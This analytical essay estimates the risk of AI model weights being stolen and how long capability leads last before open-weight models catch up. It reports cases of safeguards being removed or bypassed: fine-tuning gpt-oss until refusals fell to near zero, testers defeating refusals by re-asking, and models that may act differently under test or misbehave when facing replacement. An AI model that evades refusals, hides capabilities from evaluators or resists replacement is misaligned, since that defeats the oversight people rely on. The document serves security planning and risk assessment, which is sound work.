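A lab should count the people who can use a model separately from those who could copy its weights. If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of deliberately abusing it, the chance of at least one abuser in a given year would be over 99% among 50,000 users, about 5% among 500 people who could copy the weights, and about 0.5% among 50. The 1 in 10,000 rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real one for AI companies. A lab can therefore tolerate many users if it can detect and cut off misuse, but it should let very few people copy the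 weights. Anthropic hasn't published how many of its people could do so.

Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, one of several controls in its February report. In theory this is very strong protection, because the chance that any two of 500 people independently turn bad in the same year is only about 0.1%. But the rule also fails if an honest second person doesn't check the request, and people tend not to check up on colleagues they like. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office so that he would seem to be at work, and told Google that Ding had simply asked for the favour, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024).

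### Turning the evidence into a probability

Let p be the yearly leak chance for one developer, from insiders and every other route together. The chance of getting through one year without a leak is 1 − p. If each year is independent of the others and p doesn't change, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

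risk over T years = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If a developer has a 5% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With four such developers, there are 20 opportunities for a leak, so the chance that at least one of them has a leak is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

| Yearly leak chance | One developer, five years | At least one of four, five years | Years until one developer's leak is as likely as not |
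|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 69 |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 34 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 7 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 3 |

A lab deciding whether its own release would still be safe after a theft should look at its own risk. A government preparing for a dangerous capability to reach criminals should use the four-developer column, because it makes little difference to the public which company lost the file.

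### What a clean record proves

The lack of known thefts does not show that the yearly chance p is near zero. Four developers that have each guarded valuable weights for five years have 20 developer-years of experience between them. Even if each developer had a 5% chance of a theft every year, the probability of no thefts in that time would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Twenty clean developer-years put an upper limit on the annual leak rate, p. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives a limit of about 14% at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, 20 clean years would happen less than 5% of the time. This limit is not reassuring, because 14% a year gives a single developer about a 53% chance of a leak over five years. To rule out a rate above 5% by the same standard, the industry would need about 59 clean developer-years, and to rule out a rate above 1% it would need nearly 300.

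The limit isn't a best guess. An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives one by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a theft and one without. Zero thefts in 20 years then becomes one in 22, or about 4.5% a year. That is close to the 5% in the example, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, and with so little data that assumption largely determines the result.

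The count of twenty developer-years may also be too high. A model from 2021 was a much less attractive target than one from 2026, so the years spent guarding it are weak evidence of how well a lab would resist a spy agency now.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation so far treats "no known theft" as "no theft". In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish argued that most attacks by states go undetected. Ladish once worked on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse. He based this on leaked NSA records, in which most of the listed targets never appear in public reports of break-ins. If the public learns of only one weight theft in three, the same clean record is consistent with a yearly chance of theft of up to about 42%. If the public never learns of thefts by states, the record is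 no evidence about them, though it is still decent evidence about people who post stolen files online.

Leaks at different labs also aren't independent. Labs rent computers from the same cloud companies, depend on the same free software and hire from the same pool of contractors, so a single flaw could expose several of them at once. Suppose each lab still has a 5% yearly chance of a leak, but half of that risk comes from shared events that hit all four labs together. The chance of at least one leak in five years falls from 64% to about 47%, but the chance that all four leak rises from about 0.3% to about 12%. Shared weaknesses therefore make leaks less frequent but more widespread, which weakens any plan that relies on one lab's models staying secret after another's have leaked.

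The assumption that p stays the same every year is probably the weakest. AI tools are making attackers more capable, and each generation of models is more valuable to steal. If p starts at 5% and grows by half each year, it reaches about 25% in the fifth year, and the five-year risk is 52% instead of 23%. If security improves so quickly that p halves each year, the five-year risk is only about 9%. Because the trend affects the result so much, a lab needs to estimate whether defence or attack is improving faster, as well as this year's p.

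Finally, p depends on how many places hold the weights. If each of five storage sites has a 1% yearly chance of a leak, the total is about 5% a year. Ten such sites bring it close to 10%, and raise the five-year risk from 22% to nearly 40%. Copies run by partner companies count as sites, and so do backups, which is where the files stolen from the CIA came from. A lab can lower this part of the risk without new technology by tracking every copy and deleting the ones it doesn't need.

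I think the formula is worth having even with so many adjustments, mainly because it shows that a small yearly chance of a leak can become a large one over several years. It can't supply p, and its results aren't accurate to the nearest percentage point.

### How security buys time

Better security lowers p, which mostly delays a leak. Cutting the yearly chance from 20% to 5% means the cumulative chance of a leak reaches 50% after nearly fourteen years instead of about three. The delay matters a lot even if the weights eventually leak, because secrecy is most valuable while few others can match the model's capabilities. Suppose a model keeps a dangerous lead for 18 months. The chance that its weights leak during that time is about 28% if the yearly chance is 20%, and about 7% if it is 5%.

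However, security doesn't reduce every part of p equally. If a lab faces a 4% yearly chance of theft by criminals and ordinary insiders and a 6% yearly chance of theft by states, its total risk over five years is about 40%. If it eliminates the first risk entirely, its five-year risk is still about 27%, all of it from states. Anthropic is aiming for roughly this position, since it leaves targeted state operations out of scope.

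Many of the available measures are routine. Anthropic requires people with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, lets only approved software run on staff computers, and accepts logins to the systems that hold weights only from devices it manages. Each measure blocks some ways of stealing or shortens the time a thief has. They would not have stopped Ding from reading documents his job gave him access to, but they would make it harder for an employee to take a very large file using an unapproved program or a personal laptop.

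A lab's years without a leak are a reason to think that p was low to begin with, but they don't make the weights any safer. At a constant 5% a year, a developer that has gone ten years without a leak still has a 5% chance of one next year.

### Keeping old models keeps the risk

T in the formula covers the whole time a copy exists, and labs have reasons to keep copies for a long time. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of those it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some users are attached to particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Anthropic also thinks that models might have preferences or interests that matter morally.

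These are serious reasons, but the policy makes T open-ended. The February report lists 19 entries from Claude 1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some older models were still sold through the same four channels as the newest. Some of those older models need the company's stronger tier of protection. If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, a model exposed for 20 years has a 64% chance of leaking.

A lab can preserve a model that nobody is using without leaving it exposed. It can delete the working copies, encrypt one or two archive copies, disconnect them from any network, and divide the key among several people. A thief who steals an encrypted archive without the key can't run the model. These measures wouldn't work for a model in service, because the computers that run it need the weights in usable form.

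Suppose a model has a 5% annual risk of leaking during three years in service, then a 0.5% annual risk during 17 years in an offline archive. Its total risk over the 20 years is about 21%. Deleting it after three years would have limited the risk to 14%, so archiving it adds about seven percentage points. Leaving it in service for all 20 years would have added about 50. Some of the extra risk from archiving matters little, because a model that was remarkable in 2026 may be ordinary by 2036. But if an old model can help someone make a biological weapon, it will still be able to do so after better models come out.

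If a lab keeps every retired model in a shared archive under one key, a single theft takes all of them. The CIA's task force made a similar complaint, that most of the agency's hacking tools were not kept in separate compartments. Giving each model its own key would cost a lab very little.

### What experts expect

Few experts have published a yearly probability of weight theft, so one has to infer it from their other statements. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected state hackers had already stolen weights and other crucial secrets from AI companies. If "expected" means more likely than not, and one counts about eight developer-years of serious exposure by then, his view implies a chance of at least 8% per developer per year. The lack of publicly known thefts is compatible with that figure if, as he thinks, states are rarely caught, but this also makes his claim nearly impossible to check.

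Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was even more pessimistic in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that American labs would develop the key breakthroughs for human-level AI within one to two years and promptly leak them to China. He was writing mainly about research ideas, which an employee can memorize, unlike weights. His forecast therefore shouldn't be used as a value of p in the formula, although it does bear on how long stolen or secret weights would stay ahead.

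Ladish, also an optimist, called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because engineers already know how to secure most of the individual pieces and wouldn't need new science. He pointed out that ordinary computers are much harder to hack than they were in 2000, and that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people. But he thought protection against the most capable states could take five years of research, an estimate he took from RAND, and perhaps a third of an AI company's budget. He doubted any company would spend that much while its rivals didn't, and thought governments would have to help.

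Events since then fit his worry about incentives better than his optimism about engineering. In February 2024 he guessed that most labs were between RAND's second and third security levels. Assessments described by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third. Almost three years later, two of the richest labs were still within that range, while their models had become much more valuable to steal. The five-year estimate, which assumed that somebody would start the work, may still be right about what is possible.

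Achieving RAND's top level means defending against an attacker with about a thousand specialists, years to prepare and up to $1 billion to spend on a single operation. A lab might stop such an attacker most of the time and still face a yearly leak chance of several percent. For example, if the risk is constant, a system with an 80% chance of preventing a leak for two years has a yearly leak chance of nearly 11%, or about 43% over five years.

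Until there is better data, a lab would do well to test each policy against both a 2% and a 10% annual chance of a leak instead of arguing over a single figure. Some decisions, such as whether to delete spare copies, will be the same at both rates. If a release looks acceptable at 2% and reckless at 10%, whoever approves it should know that the decision depends on a number nobody has measured.

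## How long a capability lead lasts

Stolen weights are most dangerous while they can do things that no freely downloadable model can. For most capabilities, that period is now short. In the second half of 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly two to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. If a model has a 5% chance of leaking each year, it has only about a 3% chance of leaking within seven months, so open-weight models will usually match its capabilities before anyone steals it. This is less true of models that are far ahead of all others or never released, which are often the ones a lab most wants to protect.

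### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. The lag at release is more useful for planning because it measures how long it took for outsiders to first get the capability.

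Companies release models every few weeks or months, and an open-weight model's score rarely matches a closed model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that measuring the lag from the release of the closed model scoring just above the open one understates it, while measuring from the one scoring just below overstates it. Analysts can instead fit smooth curves to both groups and compare those.

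The measured lag can depend as much on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another as on which models are compared. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it rose to six when Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

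Public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, probably make the lag look too short because developers can train towards tests they can see. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A lab estimating when criminals will be able to do something should give the private tests more weight, since the criminals' task won't be on a public benchmark.

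Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing models over long periods is also difficult because every benchmark is a product of its era. For instance, models from 2023 all score so low on an index built from today's hard tests that their ranking is mostly noise.

Forecasts from trend lines have also been poor. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* extrapolated one index and forecast that an open-weight model would catch up with the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Doubleword's own data had given reason to doubt the forecast, since the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but had fallen slightly further behind in most other skills.

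Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the gap would close in about eleven months, but the December forecast is a good reason not to plan on that.

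### What the cyber tests found

Governments have looked most closely at hacking skills. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first public estimate of the lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

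AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst might solve the easiest, while the eight hardest normally need more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

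| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the simulated attack | Cost per short task, open-weight against closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Just under 7 months | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | More than 7 months | $0.28 against $12.50 |

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The cost figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Safeguards barely hindered the testers, who got past the few refusals from DeepSeek's model by asking again.

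The longer lag on the full attack is more relevant to a lab worried about autonomous hacking, but it rests on less evidence. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so a determined attacker might do somewhat better with them.

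The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. It put the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag is six months overall and four months in cyber. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4-Pro eight months behind, according to FutureSearch.

The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all predate April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from this result whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the same month, gave a first answer for Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to release with open weights.

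The institutes tested whether models could build exploits for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24% but far below the 76% that leading American models averaged. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. As of July, open-weight models hadn't matched the April jump in the hardest kind of exploit, and nobody knew how long that would take.

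Z.ai's GLM-5.3 closed part of that gap in August. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on the same exploit benchmark, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but that means little because the top models are already close to the maximum score.

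In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Its researchers took GLM-5.3 as the end of that lead. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote at the end of September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that similarly capable models "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free rival sound dangerous, but independent work supports the main point. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each.

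Open-weight models still trail the closed frontier on cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many cyber benchmarks in October and found that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. An open-weight model can now do the kind of thing that made Mythos Preview alarming, but less reliably.

### Release dates and completion dates

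These estimates start from the day the closed model became available to the public, or at least to some customers. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so a lab's lead begins earlier.

The measured length of a capability lead depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. Epoch AI dates the announcement of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The lag was under four months from o3's release and seven and a half months from its announcement. OpenAI may have trained o3 further between those two dates, and both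 models are its own, so this is not a case of a competitor catching up. But there is the same kind of delay before release for any model that a company tests at length before selling it.

Open-weight developers also finish their models before publishing them, but that doesn't cancel out the difference, because outsiders can't use those models until the weights are online.

### Why others catch up

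Leads used to last much longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size, 23 months later. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the first open-weight model that clearly matched it was arguably Llama 3.1 405B, 16 months later. OpenAI then released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, and DeepSeek's R1 matched that preview about four months later.

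Since then the general lag hasn't clearly shrunk. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. The three-month average is hard to reconcile with the 16 months for GPT-4, probably partly because Epoch uses a lenient rule for what counts as a match. Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a new model is. Cloutier and colleagues remark that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

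Leads are short partly because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, published 21 months later, took about a sixth as many and scores higher on Epoch's index. Running costs fall too. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A rival that starts later can therefore spend far less, and people who could never have paid for the original soon have access to the same capability.

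Published methods help too. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 to reason, and other developers could build on that without repeating the failed experiments. However, Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Even so, a company that has a good base model may need little more. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credited its cyber skills to expanded post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. If that's right, the extra post-training raised Z.ai's score on the exploit benchmark from 24% to 54% in about two months, though different testers produced the two scores.

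### How much distillation explains

Distillation is the most disputed reason for short leads. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

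The timing of one prominent case favours the second view. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for about five weeks when Moonshot released Kimi K3. That was enough time to collect outputs and use them in the last stage of training, but too little to explain how Moonshot built a model good enough to benefit from that stage.

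Distillation also can't easily copy skills that the original model's safeguards block. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so such answers would be scarce in any training data drawn from Claude. The institutes tested the American models without these safeguards, so they measured skills that ordinary customers could hardly reach. This explanation fits Kimi K3 well, but it is less reassuring after GLM-5.3, because Z.ai says it got much of the missing skill through its own training.

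The White House argued in a memo of 23 April 2026 that distilled models don't reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber skills. Both claims can be true, because a distilled model may be worse than its source overall but better at the skills its developer focused on most in training.

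Labs can slow distillation, but they can't count on stopping it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions an illicit distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. It also describes another operator, which resold Claude to researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve and returned within days of a ban. If labs stopped distillation, the lag behind the leading labs would probably grow, and a leak would do harm for longer.

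### Wider access and a moving frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguished two effects of more efficient training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More people can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Because the biggest spenders also benefit, they tend to discover new capabilities first, even as others catch up with the old ones.

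In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The best closed model by then, Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 gave more people access to GPT-5.4's level of capability, but its users were still well behind the frontier.

A leak widens access to a model in a single day but does not advance the frontier. In hacking, defenders may have a newer model than the leaked one attackers are using, which gives some protection if the defenders use it. Newer models give much less protection against biological weapons, because an old model stays as dangerous as it was. For that kind of danger, a lab should track the date when the dangerous level of capability becomes freely available, regardless of later advances. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, has argued that governments should use the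 time before then to prepare.

### Comparing the leak date with the matching date

Suppose an open-weight model matches a lab's model M months after the lab finishes it. If the lab's weights leak publicly in month L, the leak brings the danger forward by M − L months, or not at all if L is later than M. For example, if the match comes in month 7, a leak in month 3 brings the danger forward by four months. A leak in month 12 makes no difference to that capability, because an equivalent model has been available to download for five months.

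If the chance of a leak is 5% a year, the chance of one before a seven-month lead ends is 1 − 0.95^(7/12), or about 3%.

| Yearly leak chance | Match after 4 months | Match after 7 months | Match after 12 months | Match after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 6% | 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 7% | 12% | 20% | 36% |

A leak within the seven months will on average come about halfway through and bring the danger forward by three and a half months. Multiplying that by the 3% chance of such a leak gives an expected advance of about three days. By this measure, the risk of a leak matters far less than whether a rival publishes a comparable model in month 5 or month 7.

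The calculation needs a few corrections, most of which raise the estimated chance of a leak. If the lab keeps the model for three months before release and another model matches it seven months after release, a thief has ten months to steal the weights before the match, and the chance of a leak in that time rises from 3% to about 4%. If four labs have the same capability from the start and each has a 5% yearly chance of a leak, the chance that at least one leaks within seven months is about 11%.

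More importantly, a lab keeps making new models. The table gives the chance that one particular model leaks before rivals match it, but a thief will probably take the newest weights available. Suppose a lab replaces its best model every four months and rivals match each one after seven. The best model is then never more than four months old, so a thief would get its capabilities three to seven months before rivals match them. Over five years the lab still has a 23% chance of a leak, which would probably give whoever got the file about a five-month head start. A short lag limits that head start but doesn't make a leak less likely.

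Who steals the model also matters. An open-weight release reaches everyone, whereas a government that steals a model and keeps it secret gains the capability only for itself. A secret theft in month 3 therefore does little to bring forward the danger from criminals, who would still have to wait until month 7 for an open-weight model that matches the stolen one.

### When a leak still matters more

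The three-day figure assumes that rivals follow at the usual distance, but they may not after a large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber skills (90% interval three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If open-weight models had stayed on their old trend, four to seven months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, and a leak in month 3 would have brought the danger forward by eight to 11 months. GLM-5.3 got part of the way in less than five months, so these estimates look too high for exploits in general, though they may still be about right for the hardest ones.

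Epoch found the jump in capability much clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. AISLE, a start-up, claims that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. A lab should estimate separately when other models will match each dangerous skill, because a model can be a year ahead in one skill and barely ahead in another.

Leads are harder to estimate for models that a lab never releases, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query and outside testers can't measure how far ahead it is. The research prototype in OpenAI's July incident was one such model. An unreleased model's lead lasts until someone else independently develops the same capability and publishes the weights, which could take far longer than seven months. If it takes two years, the chance that the model leaks first is 10% at a yearly leak rate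 of 5%, and 19% at a rate of 10%. Withholding a model from customers doesn't make its weights any harder to steal, so the models a lab thinks too dangerous to sell are the most likely to get out through theft before anyone publishes an equivalent.

Some thieves could also improve what they take. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that a well-equipped developer can add a great deal of hacking skill to a finished model in a couple of months. A government with enough computers could do the same with stolen weights, starting from a more capable model, so its advantage might not end when an open-weight model matched the version it stole. But the same government can download an open-weight model for free and train that instead. Stealing the weights therefore saves it roughly the time open-weight models take to catch up, plus whatever that extra time lets it build first. A criminal group that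 can only run the stolen model as it is loses its advantage once an open-weight model matches it.

The lag depends on a few companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would rise from about two months to about six. If every developer stopped, it would grow by a month each month.

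Some companies have already withheld or delayed the release of model weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch's records list its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba, which has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, sells Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety checks.

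Governments haven't forced a slowdown so far. According to Mozilla, Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, and a major American lab resumed publishing them. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly don't cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). One serious attack using a downloaded model could lead governments to restrict new releases. Closed labs' leads would then last longer and their weights would become more valuable to steal, so a lab that had relaxed its security because rivals were only months behind would have to tighten it quickly.

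## Testing what a stolen copy could do

Before any theft, a lab can learn a good deal about what a thief could do with its model by attacking a copy. The lab removes the safeguards, trains the copy further for the harmful task, and compares its performance with that of models anyone can download. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a model whose weights it was about to publish. Published tests suggest that trained refusals and attempts to remove a model's knowledge give very little protection once the weights are out. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, but researchers have shown this only on small models and against attacks that used little compute.

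### Naming the likely holders

The assessment starts with who has the copy, because the same model is more useful to some people than to others. A model that can't get a beginner through a laboratory procedure might still save a trained virologist months. Zhang argues that developers often don't state which attacker they have in mind, which makes their results hard to interpret. Zhang wants them to describe the attacker before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

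*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was published by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It groups people who hold a model's weights by what they can do to the model. Ordinary users run what they download and rely on tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can retrain a model on one server, and professional teams can retrain all of it and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to the developer's.

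For a lab worried about theft, three rough profiles cover most of the ground.

| Holder | Computing power | Skill with models | Skill in the harmful field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | A few rented servers | Can run a model and retrain it lightly | Good at hacking and fraud, little biology |
| Rival company | Thousands of chips | Close to the lab's own | Little, and little reason to use it |
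| State | Thousands of chips or more | Can hire or order what it lacks | Expert hackers, perhaps weapons scientists |

Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then run without modifying anything. So a lab that worries mainly about amateurs should still test what its model could do after experts modify it.

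### Why a test of the product understates the danger

Testing a model as sold can understate what a thief could do with it, because the thief can drop its safeguards or train them away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer them. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. According to Tse and colleagues, the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

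*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind tests whether a model can do something dangerous before adding any safeguards, and adds them if it can. These tests cover part of what a stolen copy could do, but they measure the model as the lab built it, and a thief might train it to do better.

A thief can also retry a task hundreds of times without the developer noticing, whereas a customer who made hundreds of suspicious requests would risk a ban. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their hacking version of gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that needing so many attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, where defenders might notice, but not a well-resourced group searching source code on its own machines.

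Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the latest *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities. Training the model on the harmful task should help, since it rewards the model for showing what it can do, but some capabilities could still stay hidden.

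### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company trained it as an attacker might. They assumed an adversary with skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained it further for biology and hacking.

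For biology, the model practised with a web browser on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues tested it in four ways:

- **Practical knowledge:** multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how of laboratory work.
- **Protocol errors:** finding mistakes in written procedures.
- **Weapon-making stages:** the open-ended questions that the released model refused.
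- **Troubleshooting:** questions on 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had used themselves and that weren't online.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. The comparison models were a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse requests and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical knowledge but did worse on the other three in-house tests. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often not by much. On SecureBio's tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols.

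Further training improved the model's hacking much less. It was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could finish any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, poor use of tools and stopping too soon, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

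OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses these results to address two questions about the release. The first was whether attackers could train the model up to "High" capability, the level in OpenAI's safety policy at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release.

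Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI used a shifting baseline, relied on its own rules and had no outside oversight. SecureBio's tests brought in some outside evidence, but OpenAI still made the decision alone. The objection to the baseline is a good one, because if each release only has to be about as dangerous as the last, the risk can build up over several releases until it is unacceptable. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and say developers should assess absolute risk as well as added risk.

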